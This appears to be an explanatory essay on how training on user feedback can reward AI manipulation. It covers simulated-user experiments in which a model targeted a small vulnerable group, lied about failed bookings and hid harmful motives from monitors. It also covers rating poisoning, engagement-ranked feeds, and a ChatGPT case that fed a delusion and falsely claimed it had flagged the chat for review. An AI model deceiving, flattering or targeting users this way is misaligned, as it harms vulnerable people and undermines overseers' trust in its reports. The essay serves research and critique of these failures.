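Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good rating, so it can reward a model for influencing the rater, for example by hiding a failure or encouraging a choice the user will later regret. The model can learn this without any intention to manipulate, because a manipulative response only has to occur by chance and get a better rating than the honest one.

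Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ninety-eight of them approve of sound advice and disapprove of harmful encouragement, and the other two do the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up. To earn all 100, the chatbot has to recognise the two unusual users and give them harmful encouragement instead, and its reward doesn't account for the harm this does to them.

### An experiment with simulated users

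Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users, and each round followed the same steps:

1. The current model talks with the simulated users.
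2. The simulated users rate its responses.
3. The researchers label the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated ones thumbs-down.
4. They train the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and does not need two answers to the same question.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

They repeated this until the ratings levelled off. The conversations began from 128,000 different situations in four settings.

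| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge and leave out its dangers |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | The user trying something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
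| Politics | Agreeing with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, the model used a software tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the user should travel at all, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book.

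Unlike the users in therapy talk, who already had a strong urge, the users in the advice setting were undecided. If they took the harmful step, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model could therefore raise its ratings by changing what users did between messages.

Before training, the model behaved acceptably in nearly all conversations outside the advice setting, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, faster than Williams and colleagues expected, and became more extreme. They had expected slower change because KTO includes no explicit search for new strategies and relies on random variation in the model's answers. Small differences in wording must therefore have been enough to steer training toward answers that earned better ratings.

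### Targeting 2% of users

In the first therapy-talk runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since many people would value a difficult truth from a therapist. They therefore split the users into an exploitable group, which still rewarded harmful encouragement, and a second group, which rewarded sound advice. The exploitable users had background details suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent.

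When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller percentages, and it occurred even when the users were not explicitly described as gullible. Presumably the model could use any difference that reliably separated the two groups.

Being rare gave exploitable users little protection because the model could tell them apart from other users. Harmful encouragement consistently earned the better rating in exploitable users' conversations. Other users rated it worse, but their conversations looked different. If the model had been unable to distinguish the two groups, the majority's ratings would have outweighed the minority's.

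Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Backdoors usually come from an attacker, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings. Such training can adapt a chatbot to each user's weaknesses as well as their tastes.

Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting than users are. A user's messages reveal a lot about that user, but a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Paid raters are more exposed when they write the conversations themselves, because their messages then reveal something about them too.

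### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for sycophancy and toxic language using published tests. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference from the original model.

These tests use fixed prompts that do not resemble conversations with an exploitable user, so they measure how the model treats everybody else. Toxicity tests can also miss harmful messages that are warm and polite, such as one encouraging someone to start using drugs again.

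A better check is to examine conversations like those used in training. A second language model used as a judge recognised most of the harmful behaviour in therapy and political conversations, but often missed it in conversations about bookings and advice, where it was subtler. Outside evaluators may be unable to run this check because only the developer has the training conversations.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues took a model trained with users of whom 10% were exploitable and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But these results suggest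 that a monitor looking for openly hostile plans would miss most cases.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests that address the problem more directly. Real people in the US, the UK and India discuss public policy, finance and health with a model. The tests measure how often the model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. This could expose manipulation that a sycophancy test misses, but only if some participants resemble the people the model has learned to target.

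### Remedies that helped in one setting and backfired in another

Williams and colleagues first tried to remedy the problem by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. They did improve the model's scores on the published tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

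The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage them from booking. This may be harder to catch because users who decide to stay at home have no reason to complain, while those who were lied to eventually discover that they have no ticket.

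A filter can cause this shift by changing which dishonest examples remain. Suppose a batch contains 90 well-rated lies about bookings and 10 well-rated attempts to discourage the trip. The judge removes all 90 lies and only two of the attempts to discourage the trip. The eight dishonest examples left in the training data all teach the model to discourage users. Each further round of training could add more of the behaviour the judge fails to recognise.

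The judge was better at detecting harm in conversations about therapy and politics, but the trained models still behaved harmfully in them. The few borderline conversations that passed the filter were enough to teach the models harmful behavior, which became more extreme than in any example the judge had accepted.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment. ("On-policy" means the model learns from its own current responses.) A developer therefore cannot assume a remedy tested in one product will work in another.

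### How far the result applies outside the simulation

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful behaviour, but it does not measure how many real users would do so. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable and acknowledge that the advice setting, in which harmful choices reliably lead to good experiences, is unrealistic. Repeating the experiment with real people at risk of drug use or violence would be unethical.

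Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but Gemma-2 is from the same period. Most of the conversations were also very short. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

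More recent research has found a related problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent takes an action the user cannot see. When the user notices the consequence and asks for an explanation, the agent can either admit what it did or give a more favourable account.

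To solve the booking problem, a rater needs to see everything the model did and be instructed to check the answer against it. In this newer study, the reward model received the agent's private work log and reasoning as well as its answer, but answers that concealed the agent's responsibility could still earn high rewards. The reward model scored helpfulness and safety, so it could reward a reply that sounded helpful even when its input contained evidence of deception.

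A false answer may also be a mistake. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false information without a strategic purpose. In the booking experiment, the model's input included the error message, and its false claims increased as they earned better ratings. A mistake is therefore a less likely explanation, though the harm to the traveller would be the same.

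### Training on the reactions of real users

Experiments at Meta show that models exploit real users' rating habits, at least in minor ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They used its predictions as a reward signal alongside signals for helpfulness and safety.

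The helpfulness and safety signals had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. A live A/B test then compared three weights for the heart signal.

| Weight of the heart signal | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The largest increase was small in absolute terms, at about 280 additional hearts per million messages, and it came with a 16% fall in the average helpfulness score. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot had therefore learned when people gave hearts as well as what they liked.

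Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be emotionally vulnerable, but the increase does not show that the chatbot manipulated anyone. The experiment measured average behaviour and did not test whether the model treated vulnerable people differently. It confirms that training on real reactions can reward the wrong thing, but does not reproduce the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

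Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *CharacterFlywheel*, based on 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots. They found that models that predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions.

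Nie and colleagues used these predictions only to help rank candidate answers for training, relying mainly on trained raters' preferences. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new answers 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. That version reduced users' engagement depth by 2.9%. The team then treated large gaps between the two figures as a warning and aimed to keep the preference rate below 65%.

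This safeguard can detect a model that has learned to please the reward model without pleasing users, but it is less useful against one that pleases users by exploiting them. Nie and colleagues judged each version mainly by engagement, so a tactic that kept lonely people talking would look like an improvement. Protection against this kind of harm would have to come from their separate safety checks.

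### Ratings of real Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for potentially harmful influence in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Most of their evidence comes from 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

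A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. It has three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms a user's unsupported belief that relatives are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says the user should leave, without asking what matters to the user.
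- **Action distortion:** Claude writes a personal message on a sensitive matter, and the user sends it unchanged.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the individual rates are best read as estimates.

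Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

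About 2% of conversations showed moderate or severe signs that the user was vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis. This is close to the share of exploitable users in the simulation. The two figures measure different things, since a vulnerable person may still dislike harmful advice, but they suggest that a group of that size, with recognisable cues in its messages, is plausible in a real product.

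### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Approval fell below average when a transcript contained signs that the user had actually acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not their own. These users often expressed regret, for example by saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings.

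A later rating could therefore correct some errors, because a user who regrets sending a message can report it. But a user who still believes in an imaginary conspiracy may still be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it, so a later rating might not correct that error.

*RLHS* (2025) tests a form of delayed rating in which raters give feedback after seeing a simulation of what happens following an answer. Training on immediate feedback made users more satisfied in the moment, but training on hindsight feedback served their interests better. The method should help most with failures that soon become obvious, such as a false booking confirmation. It is less likely to help when the simulation omits the real consequence or the user never discovers it.

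Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a standard preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, would reward disempowering answers. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out such answers, and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to select the best response from groups of increasing size. If it favoured disempowering answers, it would select them more often as the groups grew, because larger groups would contain more of them.

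The share of winning answers that were disempowering did not change substantially. The preference model sometimes chose such an answer when a better one was available, but overall it did not strongly encourage or discourage them. This suggests that a carefully trained preference model may be a safer reward than raw thumbs-up clicks, although the two results come from very different conversations. It also means that developers cannot rely on ordinary preference training to remove the problem.

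### Why the Claude study does not show that training caused the behaviour

The high approval ratings show that training on raw clicks could create a bad incentive, but not that this incentive produced the conversations in the study. Sharma and colleagues observed a product in use and did not compare versions trained with and without users' ratings.

Differences between users could also explain why flagged conversations get higher ratings. Suppose trusting users approve of 90% of their conversations and sceptical users approve of 70%, whatever Claude tells them. If trusting users account for 80% of the flagged conversations and half of the others, approval will be 86% for flagged conversations and 80% for the rest. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, which makes the topic an unlikely explanation, but they could not see how the same person would have rated a different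 answer.

Users also usually asked for this kind of help. They asked whether they were in the wrong, or asked Claude to write a message for them. A model trained simply to follow instructions, without any ratings, might respond the same way.

Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations increased over the year, especially from about June 2025. That is roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released, but the increase was gradual and does not look like the effect of a single release. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have complained less about basic errors as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. Anthropic adds that sycophancy has declined across model generations, which does not fit a simple runaway feedback loop.

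To find out whether ratings caused the behaviour, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in their use of real ratings, and test separately how those models behave with vulnerable people.

### Deliberate abuse of ratings

Some users may also give misleading ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone if the developer trains on them without filtering. These votes could harm people who had never rated anything, whereas the harm in the earlier experiment fell mainly on the simulated users who gave the ratings.

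The 2025 experiments used one small model and a limited set of examples. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may already filter out such votes, and they contacted major providers about the weakness. A 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* found the effect with two training methods, so switching between those methods would not remove the risk.

In the 2025 experiments, adding far more ordinary feedback did not reliably prevent a dishonest user from influencing the model. As with the exploitable 2%, feedback about unrelated conversations may do little to counter consistent votes on one narrow subject.

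Several defences could reduce the risk:

- **Limit each person's influence.** Nie and colleagues let no single chatbot character supply more than 3% of the conversations in their selected data. A similar limit on each user account would make one person's votes count for less, though someone with many accounts could get around it.
- **Use votes indirectly.** A vote can prompt a trained reviewer to examine an answer without becoming a reward itself. This costs more and works only if the reviewer can recognise the fault.
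- **Check facts independently.** A developer can compare factual claims and code with reliable sources before training on them. Popularity is poor evidence that a claim is true or a program is secure.
- **Test specific changes.** General ability scores remained almost unchanged in the experiments, so they are a poor warning. A developer could instead ask the old and new models the same factual and security questions and investigate unexpected differences.

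Surprising feedback is sometimes correct (Wang and colleagues' "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma"), so filtering out every unusual vote would be a mistake. An unusual correction deserves more weight than an unexplained click if it comes with evidence a reviewer can check.

Developers also need to record which votes went into each update, because deleting abusive votes from the database does not undo their effect on the model. If developers discover the abuse later, they would have to return to a version from before the abuse and train it again without those votes. They can easily choose a version that already has the fault, as OpenAI did when it rolled GPT-4o back to another sycophantic version.

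## Can a system change what its users want or believe?

In the experiment with simulated users, a chatbot raised its ratings by leading undecided people to try something harmful that they then enjoyed. A system that changes people in this way also changes its own later inputs, because what people want and believe affects what they click, type and rate next. Retraining can strengthen this feedback loop, but a feed or chatbot that responds to each person's latest behaviour can sustain it without any change to the underlying model.

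### Ranking by predicted engagement

A social media platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so a recommendation system decides which ones to show first. The usual method is engagement-based ranking. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain, a model predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) used ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A simple version of such a ranking adds the predictions together,

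score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where each p is the chance of one reaction and each w is the weight the platform gives it. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The platform records what people do with the posts it shows them and trains the next ranking model on those records. These records can misrepresent people's interests. Suppose a user likes gardening and politics equally, but opens 10% of the posts at the top of the screen and only 5% of those further down. If the political posts are at the top and the gardening posts are further down, politics will look twice as interesting to the user. The platform can correct this error by accounting for position or by occasionally shuffling the posts.

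The user's interests may also change. After months of seeing political posts, the same person may open 12% of them wherever they appear. Correcting for position would not remove this difference, because the data now accurately describes someone the feed has changed. This is an individual feedback loop, like the loan that makes a borrower better able to repay.

Engagement can also differ from what people say they want. Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. Engagement-based ranking counts an angry reply to an insulting post as a success, even if the person replying wishes the post had never appeared.

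### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to improve people's well-being by showing them more posts from friends and family and less video to watch passively. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

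Facebook measured the change with a points system. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a family photo with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points, while a divisive political post with 10 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 610.

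The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and daily use had mostly improved, although people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. Staff also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured.

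The change affected what people posted as well as what they saw. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content because divisive posts spread furthest. A Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that "you use what works". In this feedback loop, readers' reactions determine how far a post spreads, publishers make more of what spreads, and the posts available to rank become angrier. Even a reader who never responds to angry posts may see more of them.

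These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff found and what the parties told them, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed politics. The 80% figure is one party's estimate, and publishers that had lost traffic had reason to blame Facebook. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Facebook's staff proposed reducing the influence of one part of the ranking, which promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Doing this for civic and health information limited the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it substantially reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the company's measure of success.

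### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues directly tested the difference between engagement and stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the US. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets from both sets in a random order without knowing which set each tweet came from.

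The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary around their average) and by 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a developer who looked only at usage would have seen an improvement.

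The researchers then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets they had for each person by how much that person wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the person's opponents and fewer attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they say they want could therefore leave them with a more one-sided view, although a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side.

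### Do feeds change people's attitudes?

The Twitter audit measured immediate reactions to individual tweets. To find out whether feeds change lasting attitudes, researchers have to change what people see and question them later.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation (summarised in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

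*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about video recommendations. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose their next video from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four shared the viewpoint of the last video, while others got two from each side.

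The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their political attitudes. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme, by assigning people to video sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. It also found little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that recommendations do not radicalise large numbers of people in the short term, but they do not rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable viewers.

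Experiments on X have found some changes in users' attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for a week, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes either up or down. Nothing disappeared from the feed, and participants could not notice the reordering, according to Northeastern University. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more became about two points cooler.

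In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues studied X's own ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 US users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Turning the ranking on | Turning the ranking off |
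|---|---|---|
| Chose Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The differences are in percentage points, and none in the last column was statistically significant. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

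The accounts people followed may explain why turning the ranking off had so little effect. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and political activists, and some participants began following those activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed ended up 9 percentage points higher for those who switched to the ranked feed than for those who stayed. If Facebook's ranking had similarly influenced whom people followed before 2020, turning it off for a few months might not have undone the effect.

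This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the 76% who used X's default, and the researchers could not fully account for that. The direction of the effect also depends on the platform and the period. The experiment does show that researchers cannot measure all of a ranking's effects by turning it off.

### What short trials can miss

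Suppose a feed moves people's attitudes by 0.2 points a week on a 100-point scale. If the changes last, they add up to 1.4 points after seven weeks and 10.4 after a year. If half of the accumulated change fades each week, the total levels off at about 0.4 points. The change after one week is 0.2 points in both cases, so a one-week trial cannot show which is happening.

A small average change can also hide a large change in a few people. If a feed shifts 1% of its users by 20 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average shifts by 0.2 points. To detect the effect, researchers would need either a very large sample or a reliable way to identify the susceptible users in advance.

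Trials with individual users also miss the feedback loop through publishers. A political party will not rewrite its posts because a few thousand volunteers have different feeds, so both groups in the trial see posts written to succeed under the existing ranking. An A/B test of a new ranking has the same weakness. If only 1% of users get the new ranking, publishers have little reason to adapt, but they may change what they produce once everyone has it.

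Despite these limits, the experiments by Meta and by Liu and colleagues are strong evidence against rapid, widespread changes in political attitudes. The limits are not themselves evidence of a hidden effect. To detect slower changes, researchers would need to follow people for years, ideally from when they join a platform. They could study publishers' reactions by comparing whole countries or regions that receive a new ranking at different times.

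### How a conversation can reinforce itself

A chatbot can form a feedback loop within one conversation. The model's weights stay fixed, but its input grows because each reply is based on the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers. Suppose a user asks whether an idea is promising, the chatbot calls it revolutionary, and the user's next message takes that for granted. A sober assessment would now have to contradict much of the preceding text.

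Memory can carry the loop into new conversations. If a chatbot has stored a note that the user is working on a revolutionary theory, it may treat this as fact the next day. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* describes how a companion chatbot's mirroring, flattery and persistent memory can turn a fragile idea into a fixed belief.

A user can reason sensibly and still become convinced. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made an important discovery, or odds of 1 to 9. He believes the chatbot is twice as likely to confirm a real discovery as a false one. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each confirmation should double the odds if the confirmations are independent. Five confirmations raise his confidence to 78%, and ten to 99%.

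He misinterprets the answers. If the chatbot would have agreed with him anyway, its confirmations are not evidence. Even if its first answer was informative, asking the same question again in the same conversation adds little, because the earlier answer influences the later one. A developer makes a similar mistake by retraining a model on data that the model's earlier output has influenced.

### The case of Allan Brooks

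In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, Allan Brooks became convinced that he had discovered world-changing mathematics. Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, had no psychiatric history, according to the psychiatrists Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. His conversations with ChatGPT had started with thought experiments. He repeatedly asked it whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him more than 50 times.

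Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript from Brooks and analysed it. It contained more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

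Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, models that label text automatically, on ChatGPT's messages. In a sample of 200, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. This is a single case, and many harmless conversations might also score highly for agreement. But the results suggest that tools OpenAI already had could have flagged this conversation while it was still going on.

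After about three weeks, Brooks escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2025). Gemini had not taken part in the conversation with ChatGPT, so it could assess the idea without being influenced by a million words of earlier agreement. One case cannot show how reliably a second chatbot would help, particularly if the user pasted in the old conversation or spent weeks persuading the new chatbot.

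When Brooks then tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger such a review or see whether any automatic flags existed. A user who believed the claim might never have contacted the company.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcript. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. After he objected, a second reply said that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. That advice is of little use to someone who still believes the delusion. Adler found no sign that Brooks's complaint had reached anyone who could change the product.

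### How people absorb an AI's bias

Brooks's experience was extreme, but controlled experiments have found smaller changes in ordinary people. In the experiment described earlier, participants who saw a biased AI's answers gradually became more likely to judge sets of faces as sad. Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people pick up bias from each other in the same way, by replacing the AI with human participants who had learned from the first group's answers.

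The bias did not grow when people saw answers from other people. Those who had studied others' answers judged 54.8% of the sets sad, not significantly different from the original group's 53%. The people who then saw this second group's answers did not significantly change their own. Participants changed an answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

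To separate the effect of the AI's answers from the effect of its reputation, Glickman and Sharot misled some participants about whether their partner was a human or an AI. When people believed the AI was a human, their "sad" judgements rose from 50.5% in the first block of trials to 55.3% in the last. When they believed human answers came from an AI, the figure rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. It rose more, from 50.7% to 61.4%, among people who knew they were working with the AI. The AI's more consistent bias and people's trust in AI therefore both contributed to the increase.

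Another experiment tested whether people noticed the influence. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was accurate, and another was too high by about 25 percentage points on average. The biased algorithm raised participants' own later estimates, and the accurate one reduced their errors. The two effects were equally strong relative to normal variation, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

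The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular commercial image generator. They asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They picked a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

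If people who had seen such images posted their own pictures or captions online, developers could train the next image generator on those posts and complete the loop. The experiment did not test that step. Glickman and Sharot also do not know how long the change in judgement lasts, and a shift measured minutes after exposure may fade quickly.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people's judgement of their own behaviour. They first measured how often 11 widely used models sided with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.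 The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the consequences. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be sycophantic or not.

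After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of people who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

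Telling people that advice came from an AI did not protect them from its sycophancy. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its sycophancy affected their judgement by about the same amount.

The experiments compared sycophantic advice with critical advice and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in effects could have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. They also measured people's intentions immediately after a single conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. But because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot's approval or disapproval of people's actions can change how they see their own conduct. In one of the experiments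 with imagined conflicts, a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on these judgements compared with a neutral tone.

### Clinical evidence on chatbots and delusion

Evidence on severe harm comes mostly from case reports. Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues examined 17 cases of delusions in chatbot users that were described in news articles (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite the evidence, and it is a common symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Some users believed that they had a spiritual mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, some that the chatbot was conscious or godlike, and some that it loved them. Several had started by using it for practical tasks.

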